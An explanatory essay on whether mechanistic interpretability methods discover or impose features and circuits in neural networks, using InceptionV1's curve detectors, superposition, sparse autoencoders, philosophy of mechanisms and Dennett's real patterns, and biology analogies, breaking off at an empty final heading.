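# Do interpretability methods find real parts of neural networks? Discovery, imposed structure and the analogy with biology

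## What do researchers say they find inside a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to describe the inner workings of trained neural networks as algorithms a person can follow. Its practitioners report finding parts with recognisable functions. In 2020 a team at OpenAI described "curve detectors", ten units in an image classifier that respond to curved edges. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that when the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal step represents "Texas" before the model reaches "Austin".

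Realists think that interpretability methods uncover parts that were already in the network, such as the curve detector and the Texas feature. Sceptics suspect that the methods would return something similar whatever they were applied to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives some evidence for this, listing several popular methods that produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Who is right may depend on the finding. A curve detector is a single neuron, which certainly exists, so the only doubt is whether the label fits. Researchers found the Texas feature in a second network, which they had trained to imitate the first, so it is also uncertain whether the first network contains it.

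### Neurons, directions and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

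a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, each of which reduces the network's error on some examples, and nobody assigns a job to any neuron.

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector, which is a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in this space is any weighted combination of the neurons, and how far the activation vector extends along it is a single number, just as a neuron's activation is. The neurons are therefore n of the infinitely many directions in the space.

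Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces, keeps a vector for each piece, and sends these vectors through its layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status. A researcher could apply any invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though every coordinate would mean something else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings, the vectors with which the stream begins. The argument does not apply to neurons with an activation function such as ReLU, because the function acts on each neuron separately and so gives their axes a special status.

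*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. The simplest intervention is ablation. DeepMind (2018) measured a neuron's importance by deleting it and recording how far the network's accuracy at classifying images fell. Activation patching replaces one activation with another. To test the Texas step, a researcher could run the model on a sentence about the state containing Oakland, record the activations at the suspected step, and insert them into the run about Dallas. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, those activations encoded which state it was, whereas observation alone could have shown only that some activity tends to occur when the text is about Texas.

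### The three claims of 2020

The search for such parts took its present form with Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay that made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
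3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The essay called these claims speculative, modelled their presentation on an early statement of cell theory, and described the evidence for the third as anecdotal. It offered all three both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. The normative claims could be true even if the empirical ones are false. If networks turn out not to divide into features, for example, it might still be useful to analyse them as if they did. So when a feature helps an engineer fix a model, that doesn't show that the feature is a fundamental unit.

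### The case for curve detectors

The main example was InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with about 10,000 neurons. Both the network and the results are old by current standards, but they are still worth going through because researchers have studied few neurons in any network so closely, and because they examined these neurons directly, without an intermediate tool.

The ten neurons sit in an early layer called 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover most orientations. The team picked curve detectors because they lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) supplied most of the detail in *Curve Detectors*.

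In feature visualisation, a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the neuron cannot merely be responding to something that happens to accompany curves in photographs. But these images are highly unnatural, and a neuron that responds most strongly to curves could still respond, more weakly, to something quite different in ordinary images.

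To check that on ordinary photographs, Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated 3b:379, one of the ten neurons. The photographs with the strongest activations showed curves in the right orientation, and those with slightly weaker activations showed imperfect curves. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata labelled many of the weak cases "unrelated". *Curve Detectors* therefore estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output, and put curves and imperfect curves at 55%. It attributes the rest to noise and labelling errors, and visualisations of what had activated the neuron did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That explanation is plausible, but 55% is a modest figure for a detector, and the evidence for the missed curves comes from another interpretability method.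 Photographs also bring back the problem of correlation, because many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks.

*Curve Detectors* also tested artificial curves, which removed the clocks from the images and let the team vary orientation, radius, colour and fill separately. A plain drawn arc could raise the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. The method covers only the shapes that somebody thought to draw. These included angles, which partially activate the neuron when one arm lies along its preferred curve, and activate it more strongly as the corner gets rounder. Barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, and the paper acknowledges that the neurons are fragile.

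The argument from joint tuning concerns the ten neurons as a group. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its activation fell and that of the next detector rose. This is good evidence that the ten neurons do the same job at ten different angles. Their coverage of the angles had gaps, two of them large, and the result doesn't show whether the natural unit is the neuron or the whole family.

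The evidence so far comes from a neuron's inputs and outputs, while the remaining three arguments are based on its weights. Neurons in 3b receive input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier, and the weights from a detector of similar orientation are positive along the shape of an arc. In effect, the later neuron adds up the evidence at each point for a short piece of curve at the right angle, while detectors of the opposite orientation count against it. This mechanism would produce the observed behaviour, so it is hard to attribute the label to a lucky choice of test images. However, many smaller weights remained unexplained, and the interpretation depends on the earlier neurons being labelled correctly. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, made this dependence explicit and estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well".

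Neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the ten curve detectors in the way one would expect. This matters because, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out, later layers can collapse a distinction that an earlier layer keeps, in which case a feature found in the earlier layer is spurious. The curve detectors pass this test because the next layer uses them. Ablation can test how much the final classification depends on them. Olah's talk reported an ablation result for a different unit. After the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

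For the last and most striking argument, the team wrote a small program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to their account of curve detection, for hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021) shows that the handmade neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The researcher Rohin Shah, reviewing the work in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that the handmade network had around 50,000 parameters and that its maker had set the weights without looking at the original. This result required an account specific enough to be proved wrong. But the copy did not handle varied colours and textures as the original does, so the account had left out part of what InceptionV1 computes. Similar output also doesn't prove a similar method, since two programs can give the same answer for every curve but compute it differently. The team's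 reading of the original weights makes that unlikely here.

Olah and colleagues studied ten neurons in one early layer and concluded that curves cause them to fire, that each neuron responds to its own orientation, and that any other stimulus that activates them is rare or has a weaker effect. The evidence supports these conclusions, but it does not come close to supporting the claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, because these few neurons were unusually tidy and all came from the same layer.

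### Neurons with several meanings

Other neurons in the same network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualisation showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no subtle property common to all of them. Polysemantic neurons make the network's weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

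Olah and colleagues found a clue to why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Since the network already had a clean car detector, the mixing does not look like an inability to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called the phenomenon superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A forum post, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes the two terms, which are easy to confuse. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis that would explain it.

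For example, suppose a network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number h. It can point them in opposite directions and store h = x₁ − x₂. A later step computes ReLU(h) to recover x₁ and ReLU(−h) to recover x₂. This works perfectly as long as only one of them is active. If both have the value 0.5, then h is zero and both are lost. But if each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in ten thousand, and saving a neuron may be worth those errors. The savings grow quickly with more dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

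Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce this solution. They built small networks that compress a list of invented features, x, into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the dot product of two columns measures how much one feature interferes with reading the other. With 20 features, five dimensions, and features that are usually active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the others. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. Because the researchers had supplied the features themselves, they could be sure that these toy networks used superposition. They wrote that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

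### From neurons to extracted directions

If superposition does carry over, individual neurons are the wrong units to study, especially in language models, where Elhage and colleagues report that neurons that each match a single feature seem to be rare. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program. An engineer has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables before any instruction makes sense. Similarly, an interpretability researcher has to split the activations into parts that make sense separately. Under superposition, those parts are directions that researchers can't identify from the wiring diagram.

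So researchers train a tool to find them, usually a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit, or latent, has a direction, and researchers treat that direction as a candidate feature. The worry about imposed structure becomes acute here because, unlike neuron 3b:379, which existed before anyone studied it, a latent is the product of a second round of training, for which the researcher chose the objective, the number of units and the preference for sparsity. The meaning of "feature" has also broadened, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word used for neurons, directions, the units of sparse autoencoders and the nodes of circuits.

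Later work on the curve detectors shows how the choice of tool affects what researchers find. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Some latents matched the known curve neurons, and others filled gaps between them. A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into two single-curve latents and a leftover latent that still responded to both. Suspecting that the leftover was the autoencoder's mistake, Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty, and the leftover shrank. One would expect this if the network really contains two separate curve features, but a strong enough penalty might produce the same result even if it doesn't.

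In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a tool whose units are small groups of directions instead of single directions. One group stayed active for curves at every orientation, and position within the group encoded the angle. They interpret the neurons and the latents as fragments of one continuous structure, and the large number of separate curve latents as an artefact of the autoencoder. But their tool looks for concepts that fill low-dimensional regions, so a sceptic can ask whether this structure also comes from the tool. All three analyses find that InceptionV1 encodes the orientation of curves, but whether they find ten features, more than ten or one has so far depended on the tool used.

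## What would make such a component real?

Whether the disagreement over the number of curve features matters depends on what someone means by calling a part real. A claim that a feature or circuit is real usually includes at least one of the following:

- The component has causal effects. If a researcher changes it, later activations or the output change.
- It plays the role claimed for it. A "Texas" feature carries information about Texas, and later layers use it as information about Texas.
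- It is absent from suitable controls. The method that found it does not report something equally convincing in, for example, a network with random weights.
- The evidence picks it out uniquely. No rival way of dividing up the network fits the same evidence equally well, apart from harmless differences such as relabelling.
- It recurs. Other networks, trained separately, develop it too.
- It shortens the description of the network. Someone who knows about it needs less information to predict what the network does.

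A component can pass some of these tests and fail others.

### Causes

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. The relation runs one way, so moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather. The intervention must also affect Y only through X. If an experimenter silences a brain region with a drug that also slows the heart, any change in behaviour might be due to the slower heart rate.

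Neural networks suit this account unusually well, because a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the calculation exactly. That also makes the test easy to pass, since changing nearly any neuron or direction, even a random one, affects something downstream. An intervention can show that a component is more than a by-product, but showing that it is a feature takes further evidence.

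### Mechanisms and their parts

Biologists usually want to know how a cause produces its effect. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. One of their examples is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is negatively charged relative to the outside. A change in voltage spreading along the cell repels the positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein, which turns and opens a pore. A hairpin-shaped part then moves into the pore and makes it selective for sodium, and sodium ions flow into the cell. The entities are the protein and the ions, and the activities are repelling, turning, opening and flowing.

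If a biologist writes A → B → C but cannot say what activity the second arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. A circuit diagram that shows only which parts of a network influence which others has the same kind of gap. The account of the curve detectors is more complete because it describes how the weights add up evidence along an arc.

Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and Machamer and colleagues observe that each field stops explaining at the level it finds unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, stop at molecules and ions and rarely go down to quantum mechanics. If the same holds for neural networks, the claim that features are their "fundamental unit" is partly a claim about where interpretability researchers can reasonably stop. The definition of a mechanism also leaves borderline cases unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms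 in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided strict conditions for what counts as a mechanism and tried to capture how scientists use the word.

In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something belongs to a mechanism. It belongs if it is part of the whole and changing what either one does changes what the other does. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone touches its head. One of its neurons, ALML, passes the test if removing it stops the worm from backing away, if stimulating it makes the worm back away, and if it fires when someone touches the head.

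Critics replied that the test was incoherent. Nobody can intervene on the worm's backing away without also affecting the neuron's firing, because the firing is part of the backing away, and a whole does not cause its own parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that parts and wholes do not cause each other, and restate the test in terms of a causal sequence. The tap causes the neuron to fire, and the firing causes the retreat, so the neuron lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output.

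They also require the neuron's activity to match across experiments. Suppose tapping a worm makes one of its neurons fire in bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm retreat by driving that neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. The neuron was active both times, but its firing patterns differed, so the two results do not combine into evidence about its role.

To apply this test to the Texas step in a network, a researcher would check that the feature activates when the model reads about Dallas and answers "Austin", that suppressing it spoils the answer, and that activating it in other contexts produces "Austin". The matching condition matters here because researchers can easily push a feature to ten times any value it takes on ordinary text, and the model's response may then reveal little about the feature's normal role. Craver and colleagues offer the test only as a sufficient condition,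 so failing it proves less than passing it. For example, ablating a component will change nothing if a spare one takes over.

### Roles and controls

A component can lie between input and output without standing for anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property, such as being in Texas:

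1. Information: the activations correlate with the property, well enough that a researcher could train a small classifier, or probe, to read it off.
2. Use: removing that information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
3. Misrepresentation: inserting the activations into a run about Oakland makes the model more likely to treat Oakland as a city in Texas.

The last criterion, the ability to be wrong, is part of what separates a representation from a mere trace. Smoke is a trace of fire and cannot misrepresent it, but a smoke alarm can, by signaling a fire when there is none.

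Information is by far the weakest of the three. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Probes can also pick up spurious correlations, which is one reason for controls. If a probe does as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its success isn't evidence of anything the network learned. But the control has to fit the claim. Comparison with an untrained network can help show whether training produced a feature, but not whether that feature is the only good way to divide up the trained network.

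Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the model that carries information and sometimes the property that the information is about. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a researcher may correctly identify a direction as a vehicle that the model uses all the time, but give it the wrong label. It can also be hard to say what would make a label right, such as what would make a direction represent cats rather than only cat-shaped things.

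### What it takes to describe the actual algorithm

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, two programs may both put names in alphabetical order, one by swapping neighbours and the other by sorting two halves and merging them. They match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, and either could run on many kinds of chip.

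Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers already know essentially everything about a neural network at the implementation level. A list of every multiplication that led to an output would be correct but useless as an explanation. Features and circuits belong to the algorithmic level, and the dispute is whether claims at that level can be true of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be about the model itself, rather than the surrounding system of prompts, sampling and tools. It must trace a causal chain from input to output without gaps. It must be falsifiable. It must also be "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist. They give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by claiming that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen. This explanation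 describes a causal chain, but it fails because the aether does not exist.

The definition comes with a stricter notion of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer, sᵢ, match the model's actual activations, xᵢ, over some range of inputs. This makes the realist's claim testable, and it would expose an explanation that reaches the right outputs through the wrong intermediate activations. But it does not determine how the activations divide into features, because two different sets of directions can add up to the same vector at every layer and would then match the model equally well.

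Ayonrinde and Jaburi support realism by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if networks predicted new data accurately without any internal structure that corresponds to the world. It would also be a miracle if researchers' explanations kept predicting activations layer by layer, and survived interventions, without being close to the truth. They conclude that a model has one correct underlying explanation, although they concede that there may be no clear "ontic test" for features.

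The argument gives some reason to believe that a successful explanation has identified something real, but much less reason to believe that it is the only correct explanation, because two different explanations could both succeed without any miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, themselves cite two teams whose explanations of the same model both appeared valid but contradicted each other. One of the teams may have been wrong, but the apparent success of their explanations evidently did not show which.

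### Real patterns

A component might be real without being part of the one correct explanation. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, developed this idea for beliefs, which some philosophers took to be structures in the brain and others took to be fictions. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points. "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, is also a mathematical point, but scientists take only centres of gravity seriously because they help describe real forces.

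Dennett explained what makes a pattern real using pictures of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black squares. A computer then adds noise by flipping some dots at random. Someone can send an exact copy of the result either by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule "ten black, ten white, repeat" with a list of exceptions. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

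Information theory gives the size of the saving. If the computer flips each dot with probability p, the exceptions take on average at least

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Saving before the cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 1% noise, about nine dots are wrong. Naming one position out of 900 takes roughly ten bits, so listing all nine takes about 90. A good code reduces this to 73 because the order in which they are listed doesn't matter. At 50% noise, a dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so stating the rule only makes the message longer. Between these levels, the pattern fades gradually as noise increases.

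The definition allows for patterns that nobody can see. If someone printed the same dots as hexadecimal digits, with each digit standing for four dots, hardly any reader would notice the stripes, but the short description would still exist. Superposition might similarly hide features from a researcher who looks at one neuron at a time.

The definition also rules out shortening a description just by giving the whole picture a short name. Sending the name "F" would work only if the receiver had a codebook of names for every possible picture, and in general those names would have to be as long as the pictures. By the same reasoning, anyone who says that an autoencoder's latents simplify a network should count the size of the autoencoder. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, whose work the blog Geometry Matters summarises, makes the related proposal that the more complex the interpretation a pattern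 needs, the less real it is likely to be.

Dennett then moved to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three live neighbours turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. No cell moves, but one arrangement of five live cells reappears one step further along the diagonal every four ticks, and players treat it as a single moving object called a glider. Tracking gliders lets someone predict a large grid faster than computing every cell, though stray debris can cause errors that the full computation would avoid. In a neural network, the weights and activations correspond to the cells, and features and circuits would be the gliders. So complete knowledge of the weights does not make talk of features redundant or false, though whether a given network contains such features or circuits is a separate question.

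### Two real patterns in the same data

Suppose that Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones relies on the stripes and expects to be wrong 33% of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown might call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones might answer that it is making him rich and is far easier to use. By the formula above, Jones needs 823 bits to list his exceptions and Brown needs 258. If Brown's rule takes 565 more bits to state than Jones's, their descriptions are equally long. Provided that the stripes take few bits to state, both descriptions are shorter than the full list, so both patterns are real.

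Dennett went further, arguing that two people might interpret the same woman's behaviour by attributing different beliefs to her, and sometimes predict different actions. If both predicted well in the long run, and neither could learn from those successes how to improve, then no deeper fact would make one set of beliefs her real beliefs.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review by the statistician Cosma Shalizi of a collection of Dennett's essays, cites a proof from the field of computational mechanics that the smallest model that predicts a process as well as any model could is unique, with minor technical exceptions. Jones's stripes would not qualify, because Brown predicts better. So uniqueness may return if one insists on the best possible prediction, but interpretability researchers rarely do. They could already predict a network perfectly by running it, and they accept some error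 to get an account they can follow.

Dennett assumed that because high-level models are simpler than low-level ones, they are compressed versions of the detailed behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines this inference. If that is right, a simple and successful model of a network is not automatically evidence of a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

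Another of Dennett's examples shows how a method can preserve real structure while also imposing some of its own. He made a picture in which black dots clustered around five centres and thinned out gradually between them. He then repeatedly applied a filter that gave small groups of neighbouring dots the colour of the majority, which produced bars with sharp edges. The filter added the edges to clusters that were already there. If Fel and colleagues are right about the curve latents, a sparse autoencoder does the same to InceptionV1's activations. The dependence on angle would then be discovered, but the autoencoder would have imposed the division into separate units. Since some properties of a component may be discovered and others imposed, it makes little sense to ask which is true of the component as a whole.

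### Choosing between explanations

If several explanations can capture something real, researchers need grounds for preferring one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties that they take to be signs of truth. An explanation is accurate if it makes the observed data probable, and fruitful if it does the same for data nobody had seen when it was proposed. It is unifying if it connects observations that would otherwise need separate explanations. Its simplicity can be measured by the number of things it assumes, by its length, or by the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures may rank explanations differently.

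They also borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if small edits to it do not increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the data given E, and k(E) is the complexity of E. This is the calculation from the striped pictures with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, −log Acc(E) is the number of bits needed for the exceptions, and k(E) can be the number needed for the rule. However, the virtue requires only a local maximum, an explanation better than its near neighbours, and there may be several of those. Jones's rule and Brown's could both be hard to vary.

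Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness, such as helping engineers remove a piece of knowledge from a model, as one kind of fruitfulness. That seems right, since a false account will often fail when someone uses it. But an account can help with one task for reasons that have little to do with its truth, so a single success is weak evidence for it.

### Natural kinds and recurrence

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it follows divisions that exist in nature, independently of the interests of the people doing the grouping. Gold is the standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and a chemist can learn about gold in general from one sample. Weeds are not a natural kind, because whether a plant counts as a weed depends on whether somebody wants it.

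If curve detectors are a natural kind, much of what researchers learn about them in one network should hold in others. Finding them in many networks would be evidence for this, though networks might also look alike because they learned from the same images or because researchers examined them with the same tool. A component can also be real without recurring, just as a scar that exists on only one body can still affect how the skin stretches.

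### Realism, instrumentalism and the middle position

Some realists, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi, believe that features exist independently of the analyst and also that there is one correct underlying account. They still grant that what researchers see depends on their assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are sparse and lie along directions. These realists also accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision a researcher needs, so a realist can expect several useful explanations of one underlying structure.

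Instrumentalists regard features as tools for prediction and control, much as one of Dennett's critics regarded centres of gravity as useful simplifications that are strictly false. They require only that a feature works, so it need not be unique.

Dennett called his view "mild realism". The analyst chooses which pattern to use, but has no say in whether it predicts anything. This excludes the elaborate patterns that astrologers see in events, since, as Dennett remarked, nobody has got rich by betting on them.

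Williams and colleagues take a similar position on neural networks. They criticise the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" and recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Autoencoders with different settings divide the same model into more or fewer features, which researchers often treat as a problem. Williams and colleagues answer that it is a problem only if there was a single correct division to find. They argue partly by analogy with biologists, who study the same system at many levels, from ion channels to whole organisms, without regarding the lowest as the most real. But those levels nest inside one another, whereas two autoencoders trained on the same layer may produce divisions that overlap without nesting. To cover that case, they need the stronger idea of explanatory pluralism, which holds that even models whose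 divisions don't nest can each be right for a different purpose.

They think philosophy can make assumptions explicit, separate different questions that use the same word, and help researchers tell a real obstacle from one created by their own way of explaining things. They do not suggest that it can establish which features a model has.

The choice of position affects which experiment to run next. For the curve detectors, a realist would look for an intervention whose result depends on whether the network has ten separate features or one continuous one. For instance, one could set the activations to represent an angle halfway between two detectors and see whether later layers respond as they would to a curve at that angle. A mild realist would compare how much each description shortens an account of the network, after adding the length needed to describe the tool that produced it. An instrumentalist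 would try both descriptions on a practical task and keep the one that worked better.

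## How did biology come to justify the search for circuits?

Nobody assigns functions to a network's neurons, so it isn't obvious why a trained network should have parts with specific functions. Much of the early case for looking for such parts came from biology, where researchers have spent centuries taking apart systems that nobody designed.

### Microscopes and cells

Olah and colleagues opened *Zoom In* with the microscope. By their account, microscopes had existed for around fifty years without much scientific effect when Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* in the 1660s, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The new detail did more than make zoology more careful, because it gave biologists different objects to study. They wondered whether the study of neural networks had reached a similar, if more modest, turning point. Most interpretability researchers at the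 time wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, and the essay proposed spending thousands of hours on single neurons and weights instead.

The early statement of cell theory behind the essay's three claims came from Theodor Schwann in 1839:

1. Living things have the cell as their unit of structure, physiology and organisation.
2. A cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism.
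3. Cells form freely, much as crystals do.

Biologists still accept the first two of Schwann's claims. The third was "horribly wrong", in the essay's words, because new cells come from the division of existing ones. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim is worth stating clearly even if it may turn out false. Schwann's mistake also shows that someone can be right that a unit exists and wrong about how it arises. Similarly, an error about how features form, or how widely they recur, would not refute the claim that they exist. But the example is subject to a selection effect, since Schwann is in textbooks because two of his three claims survived, while most people who proposed fundamental units that didn't survive are left out.

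### Small claims that could be wrong

Olah and colleagues also drew on biology for a way to judge the research. They thought interpretability resembled what the historian Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers disagree about what to study, how to study it and what counts as a good result. Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods with benchmarks and others with user studies, both of which tend to measure whether a method is useful. The essay instead proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making empirical claims about it that observation could refute.

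Such claims are hard to make about a whole network, so Olah and colleagues restricted themselves to tiny subgraphs. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited, and for a small enough circuit they can work out the prediction mathematically. But this rigour limits scope, because a correct account of a dozen neurons may explain little about why the network gives a particular answer. The team could only hope that claims about behaviour would eventually break down into claims about circuits.

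To get from a few circuits to many, Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of a motif from systems biology, which studies how the components of a living system work together. A motif is a pattern of connections that recurs across a network. For example, InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other over several layers. The pathways then join in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. A much cruder method, such as detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, could also have worked. The curve detectors exhibit another motif, equivariance, in which the weights rotate with the orientation each neuron detects. Anyone who understands one neuron in such a family largely understands the others. Olah and colleagues thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

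### Olah's list of analogies

Olah collected many more comparisons in a blog post, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he labelled a rough note. He warned that the analogies were speculative, favoured his own research and needed "a big grain of salt", and that he might not stand by them after more thought.

In one group of analogies, a trained network is an alien organism and interpretability researchers are the first anatomists to dissect it. The distinctive patterns of weights in a network's later layers resemble tissues, and groups of neurons that specialise in a task resemble brain regions or perhaps organs. Olah suggested that features and circuits correspond to tiny veins, mainly because there are so many of them, but called this the most abstract of the comparisons. Comparing several networks would be comparative anatomy, and following one network through training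 would be developmental anatomy.

The analogy with transcription networks is more exact. Proteins called transcription factors turn genes up or down, including the genes for other transcription factors, so the genes form a graph of excitation and inhibition much as neurons do. Olah compared the dog-head circuit to a genetic "toggle switch", in which two genes repress each other while each promotes itself. The genes interact in a loop over time, but InceptionV1 passes its signal forward through its layers, so each layer has to stand for a later moment. Olah estimated that the equivariance motif can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50. However, many of the biologists' methods for studying motifs assume that each node has few connections, so researchers can't simply apply them to neural networks, which are usually much denser.

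Olah briefly compared polysemanticity to pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects, and suggested that researchers might learn something about one from the other. The comparison provides no biological counterpart to superposition.

Convergent evolution is the analogy for universality. Separately trained networks seem to develop the same features, just as bats and dolphins independently evolved echolocation. Olah cautions that the best-known cases of convergence concern shared abilities, and it is unsurprising that two image classifiers can both recognise dogs. Universality concerns shared internal parts. Two networks with the same feature are more like two species that independently came to use the same chemical, and two networks with the same circuit are more like two species in which the same mutation arose.

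Olah once thought the resemblance between artificial networks and brains was superficial, but changed position after repeatedly finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. No analogy seemed right, though, for the way some of the largest vision models have several specialised detectors where other models have one general detector. Olah considered comparisons with branching species, larger ecosystems and duplicated genomes, and found a problem with each.

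The note compares a network to an organism, a brain, a set of interacting genes and an ecosystem, and a feature to a vein, a gene or a species. This variety is harmless in a list of research ideas, but the analogies do not form a single theory from which anyone could derive a prediction.

### The biology of a language model

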